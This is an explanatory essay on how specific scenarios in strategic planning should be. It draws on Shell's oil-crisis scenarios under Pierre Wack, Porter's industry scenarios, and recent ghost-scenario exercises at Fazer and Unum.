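# Specific or general scenarios: how much detail strategic planning needs

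## What a scenario is, and what makes one specific or general

Scenario planning is strategic planning for several possible futures instead of one forecast. Companies, governments and international bodies use it for decisions whose results take years to appear, such as building a refinery or reforming a health service. A planning team writes a few contrasting accounts of the future, called scenarios, and examines its plans against each. Early on, the team has to decide how specific the scenarios should be. Some describe the whole world in a page, without dates or particular actors. Others follow particular governments or firms through a sequence of dated events. The choice affects how much work the scenarios take, how easily managers mistake them for predictions, and which decisions they can support.

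### Scenarios, forecasts, projections and trends

Planners use the word "scenario" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it can mean almost any statement about the future, and they distinguish it from trends, projections and forecasts. Suppose a hospital group must decide whether to build a ward for patients over eighty (the figures here are invented). A *trend* is a direction of change already under way, such as a rise in the number of people over eighty in the region. A *projection* is a calculation of where things will stand if stated assumptions hold. For example, at present rates of death and migration, 60,000 people over eighty will live in the region in 2040. A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that anyone can later score against the outcome. An example is that there is a 70 per cent probability that these patients will need more than 900 beds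 in 2040.

A *scenario* is a plausible, internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, offered as one of a set. In one scenario for the ward, the national health insurer starts paying for nursing at home in 2031. Families accept the offer, nurses leave the hospitals for home-care firms, and by 2040 the group owns beds it cannot staff. In another scenario, the insurer might refuse to pay for home nursing.

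Most scholars use "scenario" in roughly this way. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, gathered 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. "Future" appeared in 53, and the other common ideas were an external setting outside the organisation's control, plausibility, and narrative form. Their sample leans towards one school of the method, and a word count cannot show how much weight an author gives to each idea. Still, the result is evidence against the common complaint in the field that nobody agrees on what a scenario is.

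In practice, the most important distinction is between scenarios and forecasts. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) distinguishes them by method, with scenarios resting on plausible assumptions rather than extrapolating the past. Shell, the oil company whose planners did much to spread scenario planning, warns readers that its scenarios are not predictions of what will happen or probably will, nor statements of what should happen.

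### Origins

Both parts of Shell's warning go back to the method's origins in two countries, where it had different aims. In the United States it grew out of military planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked there from 1947 to 1961, used hypothetical sequences of events to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) describes the technique as a response to the limits of an older method, in which analysts assigned probabilities to outcomes and looked for the best expected result. The name came from the cinema. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested "scenario" because the newer word "screenplay" lacked dignity, and Kahn liked that "scenario" emphasized making a story.

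In France, Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice at the same time. Berger's school, *la prospective*, arose from dissatisfaction with predictions from quantitative models, according to *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo). According to Harvard Business Review's *Living in the Futures* (2013), the Americans came to attach likelihoods to outcomes, while the French concentrated more on what should happen. Kahn does not fit this contrast well, because he insisted that a scenario was not a predictive device. Shell began developing its own version in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led much of that work, knew Kahn's approach, and *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* (Davis, 2002) lists *la prospective* among his other influences. Scholars call the resulting school "intuitive logics". Its practitioners judge a scenario by whether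 it is plausible, not whether it is probable or desirable.

### What is settled and what is open

Scenario writers treat some parts of the future as more certain than others. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, uses the term *predetermined elements* for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain can tell that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

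McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* sorts predetermined outcomes into four kinds: demographic trends, economic action and reaction, the reversal of unsustainable trends, and scheduled events. For the hospital group, the growing number of people over eighty is a clear example of the first kind. Everyone who will be over eighty in 2040 is already past sixty-five, so every scenario the group writes should include this increase.

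A *critical uncertainty* is an open question that matters greatly to the decision and whose answer distinguishes one scenario from another. In the procedure that Farber and Lakhtakia describe, planners list the factors that affect their problem and rank them by importance and by uncertainty. They then build the different scenarios around the factors that rank highest on both. For the ward, the insurer's policy on home nursing would qualify. The price of bandages would not, even if it were hard to predict, because it matters little to the decision.

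Separating predetermined elements from uncertainties takes research, and the first attempt is often wrong. Wack found that closely studying how uncertainties interact could show that some were predetermined after all, because many of the imagined outcomes were impossible. He also thought that errors in work on the future came more often from poor observation than from poor reasoning. There are seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast, but they limit what a scenario writer may invent.

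### Tests of a good scenario

Writers on scenario methods usually want a scenario to be plausible, consistent, relevant and challenging, though their lists vary. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami also score completeness and transparency. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) add creativity and note that little research exists on judging scenario quality.

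A scenario is plausible if the reader can follow how its events could happen. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, by Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, treats plausibility as separate from probability, consistency and desirability. A scenario is consistent if its parts can be true together. For example, nurses cannot leave the hospitals in 2033 and fully staff the new ward in 2034 unless something brings them back. A scenario is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, points out that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence policy when they present irrelevant information. A scenario is challenging if it contradicts something the managers take for granted.

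Plausibility and challenge can conflict, because managers judge what is plausible by the assumptions that a challenging scenario puts in doubt. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, co-written by an insider with three decades at the agency. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which preserved the centre's accustomed role. The centre later came to accept the integrator idea and formed alliances with industry. One case proves little, but it suggests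 that calling a scenario implausible is a weak objection unless the objector can name the step that could not happen.

The scenarios in a set must also differ from one another in structure, meaning that different causes are at work in them or different actors prevail. Wack criticised scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. Such a pair only repeats what managers already know, that the price may be low or high. Davis, who led Shell's scenario team, describes a pair from 1995 that differs in structure, although the world economy opens up in both. American-style individualism and fierce competition work best for exploiting the opening in *Just Do It!*, while the government-led cohesion of parts of Europe and Asia works best in *Da Wo*. Published definitions mention this requirement less than any other, with words for difference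 making up only 6 per cent of the terms that Spaniol and Rowland analysed.

### Scope and detail

A manager who asks for "something more specific" than a scenario about the world economy may want a smaller *scope* or more *detail*. A scenario with a smaller scope covers less of the world, such as a single country, market or investment. A more detailed scenario gives more information about whatever it covers, including causes, actors, the order of events, dates and quantities. Kahn came close to this distinction in 1973, when he wrote that scenarios, whatever the size of their subject, describe events "in more or less detail with more or less explanatory acumen".

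Practitioners have settled terms for a scenario's scope. A *global scenario* concerns the general business or political environment, and a *focused scenario* concerns one decision, project, country or market. Davis describes a World Business Council for Sustainable Development project that produced three global scenarios, then focused ones on energy and biotechnology and regional ones for the United States. Practitioners have no comparable terms for detail, which may be why people so often mistake a focused scenario for a detailed one. Scope and detail vary independently, as four examples show.

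| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide scope** | The three world forces that Davis names: globalisation, liberalisation and advancing technology | The world oil market as Wack studied it, through the separate interests of Iran, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria |
| **Narrow scope** | The French energy market in an early scenario of Wack's: plentiful natural gas and a liberalised oil regime | Iran's oil alone in Wack's charts: yearly output in barrels, with reserves that grow for five years and then shrink for five |

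The top left-hand entry is what a global trend report usually contains, but strictly it is not yet a scenario. It becomes one when someone works out how people will respond to the forces. Shell's team did this in two scenarios looking out to 2020. In *Business Class*, a connected global elite drives events, and in *Prism*, countries find their own paths of development. Both scenarios are still broad, and the difference between them is clear without dates or quantities.

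### Kinds of detail

"Detail" also covers several things, some more useful to a planner than others. Farber and Lakhtakia quote two questions that Kahn and Anthony Wiener set for a scenario in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*: how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent, divert or help the process. The answers must give causes and actors' choices, but they don't need dates or numbers.

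Causal steps give a critic something to examine. In the hospital scenario, the beds stand empty because nurses leave for home-care firms. The group can check that link against wages and working hours in both kinds of job, and if the link fails, the story fails too. Actors' interests explain why they take these steps. The insurer pays for home nursing because a nurse's visit costs it less than a night in hospital, and a planner who knows this can work out what the insurer would do in situations the scenario leaves out.

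Timing includes order and dates. For the hospital group the order may matter more, because the group is free to cancel only if the insurer changes its policy before the builders start. A date is well founded when it follows from a predetermined element, as the arrival of the flood at Benares follows from the speed of the river. Otherwise it is an assumption, and the writer should mark it as one.

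Numbers suit some parts of a scenario better than others. i2Insights' *Designing scenarios to guide robust decisions* (2019) describes the common practice of combining a storyline with a numerical model. The storyline covers social, cultural and institutional factors that lack adequate data. A storyline alone is not enough for some decisions. Chermack and colleagues cite work on mergers and large infrastructure projects in which narrative scenarios often lacked the "numerical granularity" needed to set a bid or an investment date. They also report a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, whose temperature projections, datasets and parameters varied so much that investors could hardly compare one firm with another. Most of the companies disclosed little about the assumptions behind their scenarios, which readers need to make much use of the figures.

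The last kind of detail is colour, such as a character's name, a line of dialogue, or rain on the empty car park of the new ward. Colour has no bearing on the decision, but it helps people remember a scenario, and Davis lists memorable communication among the things Shell learned to value. An editor can find colour by deleting a sentence and checking whether the case for the ward has changed.

### What a planner gains and gives up

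A narrower scenario is easier to apply to a particular decision. The hospital group can compare its building plan directly with a story about home nursing, but it would first have to work out what a story about the world economy means for its beds and nurses. A narrow scenario also leaves out forces that start outside its scope, and it is less useful to other parts of the organisation. A wide scenario can serve many units at once, but each has to work out the implications for itself. Shell's managing directors required every planning unit, of which there were more than fifty by 2000, to show that its strategy would hold up against both the global scenarios and focused work on countries and selected businesses.

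More detail gives readers more to dispute, such as a doubtful link in the argument, and more to act on, such as a date to compare with a construction schedule. It also adds work to every scenario in the set. Each added condition can lower but never raise the probability that events will match the story, although readers may well find the fuller story more convincing, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A sparse scenario is quicker to write and covers a wider range of possible events, but readers must supply the missing steps, and two managers may supply different ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* credits the method with capturing "a whole range of possibilities in rich detail". A team with limited time usually has to choose between more scenarios and fuller ones.

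## What Shell learned from scenarios that changed no decisions

Shell's planners faced the choice between more scenarios and more detailed ones when they first tried the method around 1970. Wack described what followed in two articles in 1985, three years after he left the company. His account became the best-known case in the field, and much of it is about failure. Two early sets of scenarios gave managers nothing they could act on, and a third, though much better researched, changed behaviour in only a minority of the company.

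### The French trial

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a system that covered the whole chain from the oil well to the petrol station and looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the next five in outline. Six years was too short for a company whose projects took so long to build, so Shell asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. Wack worked for one of them, Shell Française, and tried Kahn's technique there.

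He started from two uncertainties. Natural gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil in France, and nobody knew how much would be available. The French state also favoured national oil companies, which held down Shell's market share, but membership of the European Community might oblige France to liberalise its oil market. He combined large or small gas supplies with a liberalised or unchanged oil regime to produce four scenarios.

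The team then had to decide how fully to describe each of the four scenarios. Writing them all in the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work. Shell later avoided this by building flexible simulation models and keeping specialists on hand who could quickly assess the consequences of a change. Its planners could then produce detail when they needed it.

The strategies that came out of the exercise were more disappointing. Wack calls them obvious, simplistic and conflicting. Reading that gas may be plentiful or scarce doesn't help a manager decide what to build, any more than reading that oil may be $20 or $40 a barrel does.

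### The 1971 set

The fifteen-year studies from across the company shared the same main conclusion, that the long-oversupplied oil market would become a sellers' market with almost no spare capacity, and the world would depend on the Arabian Gulf to make up the difference. Shell doubted that its forecasting methods could handle such a change, so in 1971 it began to try scenarios for the whole group while keeping the old planning system alongside them.

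The first set contained four scenarios. Scenario I had no surprises, and the team took it almost whole from the old system. In Scenario II, the governments of the oil-producing countries tripled their tax take in 1975, when the Teheran agreement on oil revenues came up for renegotiation, and economic growth and demand for oil weakened. In Scenario III, the economy grew at half the rate of Scenario I, with protective tariffs and more emphasis on leisure. In Scenario IV, coal and nuclear power took part of the market from oil. For each scenario, the planners charted the producer governments' take in dollars per barrel up to 1985.

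The scenarios covered a wide range of futures, and each was internally consistent. Wack heads this part of his account "OK as numbers but" because top management could do nothing with them. Turnbull (2022), a historian who has worked through Wack's papers, confirms the poor reception in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*. He writes that a presentation to executives in June 1971 prompted little action, although he counts three scenarios where Wack counts four.

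Wack rejected the explanation, often given by planners in this position, that managers cannot deal with uncertainty. The same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploring for oil. For those decisions they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk, whereas the scenarios gave them a range of outcomes and no grounds for judging among them. Wack calls these *first-generation scenarios*. Planners can learn from them how a system works and what to study next. *Decision scenarios* rest on an analysis of the forces at work and change what managers assume about their business, so that managers can use their own judgement.

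### Producers and consumers

To get from one kind to the other, the planners studied the people who would sell and buy the oil. For each major producing country, they asked how large its reserves were and how much revenue it could usefully spend, which they called its absorptive capacity.

Saudi Arabia had vast reserves. The oil companies reasoned that it would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but in every scenario except the low-growth one, this would earn more than the government could purposefully spend. Money in the bank would lose value through inflation and devaluation, so the Saudis would do better to leave the oil in the ground. Iran could spend its income, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, and it stood to gain by raising prices instead of output. Wack adds that Shell's planners would have done the same in Iran's place. When the team sorted the countries by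 reserves and capacity to spend, it found none with ample amounts of both. If Indonesia, with its large population and great need of funds, had owned Saudi Arabia's oil, the growth in Scenario I might have been possible.

The planners expected a sudden jump in demand for imported oil. Imports had grown for many years by about one million barrels a day each year, and then for a long time by about two million. In the United States, oil production had peaked and gas production levelled off in 1972. Companies had left coal undeveloped because they expected nuclear power to replace it, but too few nuclear plants were working. Imported oil would therefore have to meet most of even a 3 or 4 per cent rise in American energy demand. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12 per cent a year, and its demand for oil by some 20 per cent.

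Importers would soon want more oil than producers had any reason to supply, so the planners concluded that a disruption was a predetermined element. They did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise, or how governments and companies would react.

### The A and B families

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios to top management, in two families. In the A family, the disruption came in 1975 with the Teheran renegotiation. Private enterprise dealt with the shortage in scenario A1, governments intervened in A2, and in A3 no solution appeared and an energy crisis followed.

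The B family started from what most managers at Shell already believed, that there would somehow be enough energy, and set out what would have to happen for this to be true. In B1, ten years of low growth kept demand down, although a boom was already starting and no government would willingly accept the unemployment that low growth would cause. In B2, producers and consumers all behaved with great foresight. The planners could not justify B2 rationally, but included it because the worst outcome does not always occur.

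Shell's planners called B3 the "three miracles" scenario because it required three unlikely things to happen. First, oil companies had to find enough new oil to meet demand in 1985. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 per cent chance of yielding the amount needed, and B3 required every province to succeed. If there were only three provinces and their chances were independent, the probability would be under 3 per cent. Second, the producing countries had to pump this oil at whatever rate consumers wanted and bank the proceeds. Third, because no spare capacity would remain, there could be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand during the period.

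The planners spelled out the conditions of the official view until managers found it hard to believe, whereas writers usually add detail to make a future more believable. According to Wack, top management paid attention mainly because the B family of scenarios discredited assumptions many of them relied on. Top management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries.

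Meetings with the next level of managers ran unusually long, and the planners thought they had won over much of the audience. Over the following months they learned that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack does not explain how he got this figure, but it counts against his own work, so there is little reason to think it is too low.

He partly blamed the design, since six scenarios were far too many and they had codes instead of names that conveyed what drove each one. His main explanation was that every manager decides using a mental model of the business. The prevailing model at Shell was to explore, drill, build refineries, order tankers and expand markets, so a manager could find the A scenarios fascinating and still order a tanker. Until then the team had tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass it when it later compared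 them with events, but now it set out to change the managers' mental model.

### The 1973 set

In the 1973 scenarios, the planners treated the disruption as given and dropped the B family. The boom had ruled out B1, and B3 still depended on its miracles. They dropped B2 because talks with governments had persuaded them that ministers would react only after the disruption.

Many executives were still reluctant to stop building in the middle of a boom, so the team wrote them two *phantom scenarios*, which the planners considered illusions. In one, the disruption came five years late, the typical time needed to bring a new oil facility into service. In the other, it came fifteen years late, the time needed to pay off the facility's cost. Shell could use these scenarios to measure how much it would regret preparing for a disruption that failed to arrive, a calculation that has since become part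 of the search for no-regrets moves. Managers could take part without accepting the planners' timing, because they were estimating what a mistake about timing would cost.

The team also told each part of the company what the disruption would mean for its own work.

| Audience | Message | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and production | You are about to lose most of your concessions and mining rents | Build a new relationship with the producing countries |
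| Refining, transport and marketing | You are about to become a low-growth industry | A year or two of market growth will no longer cure overbuilding |
| National operating companies | The shock will affect each country differently | Decide strategy locally, since France will probably intervene more than West Germany |
| All managers | The shock may come before, during or after a business downturn | Prepare for a much deeper recession than usual |

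The last of these came from three simulations, one for each position in the business cycle. The planners had no basis for choosing a date, so they worked out what difference the date would make.

### What the 1971 set lacked

The 1971 scenarios already had figures, which a manager who calls a scenario too vague to use may well be asking for. They lacked an account of why events would happen, actors with interests of their own, and any connection to the worries of a refinery or exploration manager. The planners kept the scope at the world oil market throughout, and in 1972 they still quantified volumes, prices and the effects on individual producers and consumers. That year they also added the causes and actors, which was enough to interest top management and influence up to a third of the decision centres. They added the connection to each business in 1973.

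Other things besides the scenarios changed over these three years, so the effect of each addition the planners made is hard to isolate. The oil market grew tighter, and managers had longer to get used to the idea of a crisis. Arab producers imposed their embargo in October 1973, and Wack writes that this convinced any managers who still had doubts. In their history for Harvard Business Review, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers date six scenarios to January 1973 and two more, about an energy shortage, to nine months later. If those two are the set Wack has in mind, they appeared in about the month the embargo began. Nobody can say how many decisions the tailored messages would have changed without the embargo.

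Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, give more weight to who owned the scenarios. They say Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, had a far deeper impact because senior leaders took charge of them. Shell also had to train people and redesign its whole planning system for the method to become established. This explanation is compatible with Wack's, but it implies that better writing alone would not have been enough.

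### How well the story holds up

Wack was describing his own work, twelve years after the crisis. Later accounts were often more flattering. In strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* (2003), the journalist Art Kleiner credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell to prosper more than its rivals. *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the industry for its weak finances in the late 1960s, and it became one of the two leaders, with Exxon. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with billions of dollars in financial gains from refineries and installations that it sold or chose not to replace. Neither claim is easy to check, because a company can rise for many reasons and the size of the gain depends on what Shell would have built without the scenarios.

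Records suggest that Shell's planners foresaw the oil crisis less accurately than legend has it. They were right about the direction and the cause, and eventually had the date within about two years, but they badly underestimated the price. Kleiner writes that in 1972 and early 1973 they warned of oil at up to $10 a barrel, when it cost $2. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports lower figures from the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A paper of January 1971 had no price above $2.75 for 1975, and the highest price in the book of January 1973 was $6.15. The actual price in 1975 was about $13. The planners' timing was also poor at first. Turnbull found in the government's archives that when a Shell chairman helped to warn the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in October 1971, the crisis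 was thought to be ten to twenty-five years away. By September 1972 the planners had brought it forward to 1975.

Shell was also not alone in seeing trouble ahead. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, cites a study in which Shell's rival BP foresaw as early as 1967 that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, would constrain supply. Turnbull notes that BP warned the Heath government as well. Even Kleiner writes that everybody in the oil industry knew, but nobody was prepared to do anything. Wilkinson and Kupers conclude that there are no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Their testimony is strong because both had worked for Shell and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of its scenario work. Any case for the scenarios therefore has to rest on how Shell used a warning that others also had.

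Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls a direct link to better strategy or financial success questionable, and attributes much of Wack's reputation to business publishing. The accounts that seem to confirm one another come from a small circle. Kleiner wrote one of the earliest and ghostwrote two more, for the former Shell planners Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Former members of the scenario team, including Wilkinson, donated the public archive of the scenarios at Oxford. Turnbull welcomes Fosbrook's more skeptical account but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work did influence the company. Andersson argues that Shell also wanted the scenarios to persuade managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. If she is right, counting the investments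 that changed would measure only part of what the scenarios were meant to do.

Some decisions can be traced to the scenarios, and not all of them were good. Shell's scenario team was interested in coal and nuclear energy in 1971, and Jefferson connects its work that year to Shell's purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business. Shell gave up the stake in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later recalled that the team's work "resulted directly" in investments in coal and nuclear power. Turnbull dates Shell's move into other fuels to 1967, so the 1971 scenarios can have been only part of the cause. Still, although top management found those scenarios useless, they may have helped to justify an expensive mistake.

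The problem of unused scenarios came back in the 1980s. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell's top managers largely ignored plausible and challenging scenarios about global growth and shifts of power. People at Shell have variously said, among other things, that the planners had stopped listening to executives and that they wrote too much about the wider world and too little about energy and Shell. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, responded by interviewing the company's leaders at length. Such interviews are still used today to fit scenarios to their users.

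A scenario closer to a particular business had more influence in the same period. In November 1979 Shell's European organisation, where Jefferson then worked, issued *Hard Times*, in which oil prices rose sharply, fell and then partly recovered. In 1981 senior managers were pressing the refinery planners to make a case for expansion, and Jefferson says he used the scenario to talk them out of it. He is recalling his own success, but he names the decision, the year and the part of the scenario that was relevant to it, which few accounts of Shell's global scenarios do.

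Wilkinson and Kupers judge from their interviews that focused scenarios created business value directly, by enabling better decisions, and that global ones did so "only indirectly". They give no tally of decisions or profits. Their judgement fits Wack's experience in 1972 and 1973, when a story about the world oil market had little effect on most managers until the planners worked out what it meant for each business. The planners still needed the wider story, because a study confined to Shell's refineries would not have shown why Saudi Arabia might prefer to leave its oil in the ground.

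## Setting the scope around a decision

Shell's planners did not work out what their scenarios meant for each business until 1973, two years after their first set. A team can instead start by choosing a *focal decision*, the choice that the scenarios should inform. For example, a hospital group's board might have to decide whether to approve a ward for patients over eighty next spring. A planner can then test each fact by asking whether it could change the board's vote. A broad topic such as "the future of health care" provides no such test, so almost any fact about medicine or politics could go into the scenario.

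### From the decision to the uncertainties

The planners also need to know who will decide. The group's finance director has to repay the loan for the ward, and the head of nursing has to staff the ward, so they will have different questions about the same future. If the board will vote, the planners should write for the board.

The scenario horizon depends on how long the decision will bind the organisation. Porter (1985), in *Competitive Advantage*, advises planners to match it to the time horizon of their most important investments. If the loan for the ward runs to 2040, scenarios that stop in 2030 leave out ten years of repayments and the possible change in the insurer's policy in 2031. A lease that the group could cancel after three years would need a much shorter horizon.

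The planners then interview the people who will decide. When Joseph Jaworski succeeded van der Heijden as head of Shell's scenario team, he spent his first six months on more than 100 individual interviews with executives, each lasting three or four hours, according to Harvard Business Review. He asked about their main concerns, their hopes for the future and what they felt unsure about. Few organisations can spare 300 hours of executives' time, but interviewing a board of ten is manageable.

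The planners use the interviews to write down the future that the deciders already assume. The hospital board may assume that the insurer will go on paying for hospital care, that the group can recruit nurses, and that families will want their parents in a ward. The planners should choose the critical uncertainties only after this step. Otherwise they are likely to pick whatever is in the news or interests them personally, and the finished scenarios may never address the assumptions behind the board's planned spending.

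### Ghost scenarios

In *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, Lang and Ramírez (2024) observe that business leaders tend to work with a single view of the future that nobody has made explicit, which they call a *ghost scenario*. One of their examples in MIT Sloan Management Review is the British rail network, whose engineers designed the track for air temperatures of up to 27°C. In July 2022 the air passed 40°C for the first time on record in Britain. The rails reached 62°C and bent, and operators cancelled many trains and slowed others to 60 miles an hour. The design had rested on an unstated assumption that the climate would stay the same.

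In the magazine's winter 2026 issue, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure (*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*). Planners list the assumptions behind the current strategy, senior managers pick the few they most want to examine, and the team writes scenarios that contradict those.

Fazer, a Finnish maker of confectionery, bread and plant-based drinks, started with questions about itself, such as what would happen if sales volumes fell by a tenth or more, or if margins collapsed. These did little to broaden anyone's thinking. The strategy team then interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that they agreed the business held, many of them about supplies of raw materials. The management team helped narrow the list to three or four, although a two-day workshop of 20 senior staff in March 2024 worked on eight. Within two months of starting,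 the team had about six futures, and it later dropped a few that were too similar or too loosely related to the core assumptions.

One of Fazer's scenarios assumed that countermeasures would fail, and traced how rising seas and temperatures would affect the crops the company buys. Managers had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions. With this scenario they also had to consider where their ingredients would grow, and the team gave them projections of future crop-growing regions.

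Unum Limited, a British insurer that provides employee benefits, had less time. It began in January 2025 and needed scenarios by mid-March, because its board would see a draft of its 2030 strategy in May. The strategy team based the ghost scenario on a recent survey of executives and interviews with them. Most executives expected current trends to continue and AI to disrupt the job market moderately. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale. They mapped a sequence of events that could lead to a given outcome by 2040. Unum chose 2040, ten years beyond its strategy, to encourage broader thinking. The final set contained the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed in how AI affected demand for workers and how far the government intervened in the labour market.

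Both cases show that a company can produce scenarios about its own assumptions in two or three months. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that language models halved the time needed to produce the narratives and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40 per cent at Unum. It is less clear whether the scenarios improved any decision. Ramirez and colleagues name no investment or product that either company changed as a result. Two of the four authors work at the companies, and the other two direct scenario and foresight programmes at Oxford. The method also depends on insiders being able to recognise their own assumptions. Unum guarded against blind spots by inviting a public affairs consultancy and an executive who had recently held a senior post at a close competitor.

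### Porter's industry scenarios

Michael Porter, a strategy scholar at Harvard, argued for a smaller scope in 1985. He used the word *macroscenarios* for scenarios about the national or world environment, with variables such as growth, inflation, energy prices and protectionism. Early users of macroscenarios were mostly oil, natural-resource and aerospace companies, whose fortunes depend on these variables. Diversified companies usually wrote their scenarios at head office, so they too chose variables that affected many businesses.

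Porter considers macroscenarios relevant but too general to set strategy in a particular industry on their own. He argues that few features of the world economy have important strategic consequences outside the most basic industries. Macroscenarios also leave out new technology and the behaviour of competitors, which can matter more. He thinks this is why many operating managers distrusted macroscenarios.

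Porter's alternative is the *industry scenario*, an internally consistent view of how one industry could be structured in the future. The planner goes through the five forces that he believes determine competition (new entrants, buyers, suppliers, substitutes and rivalry among existing firms) and asks what could change in each. Events in the wider world still matter, but only through their effect on the industry.

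Porter works through the example of the American chain saw industry in 1973. Loggers and farmers bought most saws, from dealers who also repaired them. Then higher energy prices and the popularity of do-it-yourself brought in householders, who used their saws less and were willing to buy them from department stores. Porter lists eighteen open questions about the industry and removes those whose answers would follow from others. Safety regulation, for instance, would probably arrive if more amateurs bought saws and had accidents. Four important variables remain: how many householders would buy saws, how quickly ownership would spread, what share of sales would go through dealers, and how many of the other saws would carry a retailer's own brand.

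Some of the results would be hard to guess from a macroscenario. Medium demand from householders might be more troublesome than very high or very low demand, because several competitors might build efficient new factories at once when there was room for only one or two. Dealers could also lose much of their share, then regain it when first-time buyers moved up to larger saws that needed servicing.

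Porter relies on reasoning and this one long example, but does not test whether firms with industry scenarios did better than others. His view resembles Wack's, but the two are not independent, since Porter thanks Wack for comments on the chapter.

### Two sets of scenarios or one

Porter would keep macroscenarios, because the changes that are hardest to anticipate often begin outside an industry, as when microcomputers surprised companies that had never dealt with electronics. He suggests that head office give macroscenarios to each business unit, whose managers then write industry scenarios. This is a two-stage design, with global scenarios to explore the surroundings and focused ones to inform a choice.

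The foresight consultant Andy Hines has described how the two-stage approach fell out of use. Napier Collyns, a colleague of Wack's, told him that Shell's method used a set of exploratory scenarios, then a set of decision scenarios. Global Business Network, a consultancy, later popularised a single set of four scenarios built on a 2×2 matrix of two uncertainties. Its consultants still addressed decisions, in a final workshop that interpreted the scenarios for the client. Hines finds the change understandable given the budgets available, since one set cost less than two. He adds that exploratory scenarios may be the ones that companies publish, while they keep the decision scenarios private.

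A single set of scenarios can easily stay at the exploratory stage. Mind Tools reproduces a matrix whose focal question is the "general tenor of commercial life on a global scale" in 2020. One axis is whether people see themselves as individuals or as members of a community, and the other is whether society fragments or strengthens. A chain saw manufacturer could read all four scenarios and still not know whether to sell through department stores.

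Hines would bring back the two stages for high-profile projects, once an organisation has built some experience and goodwill. He equates exploratory scenarios with global ones and decision scenarios with focused ones. Shell's history does not quite support this pairing, since the 1972 scenarios that interested top management still covered the whole world oil market.

### The case for a wide scope

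A wide scope makes most sense when many people with different decisions will use the same scenarios. Rueda-Sabater, in *A taste of the future will help you navigate uncertainty*, sketches three worlds for 2030–2035 and keeps them global and very broad so that readers can explore what they imply for their own organisations. Singapore's government also runs broad scenario exercises regularly, and its Centre for Strategic Futures helps different parts of the government work out the implications.

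Shared scenarios also give people a common vocabulary. Until 2005 Shell had two parent companies, two headquarters and largely autonomous national businesses. Wilkinson and Kupers write in Harvard Business Review that scenarios helped hold the company together and spread concepts such as resilience in the 1970s and sustainable development in 1989. Fifty planning units, each with its own focused scenarios, would have had trouble comparing their conclusions. A company can also miss a risk its units share. Porter points out that one variable may threaten several businesses at once, and that only someone looking across all of them can see the total exposure.

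Scenario work sometimes starts before there is a decision to make. In the mid-1980s Shell's chairman, Lo van Wachem, told the scenario team to consider how concern about sustainability could affect the energy business. If the team had waited for a focal decision, it would have started much later. The work took years to influence opinion in the company, whose 1998 sustainability report was among the first from a major energy company to acknowledge the challenge of climate change.

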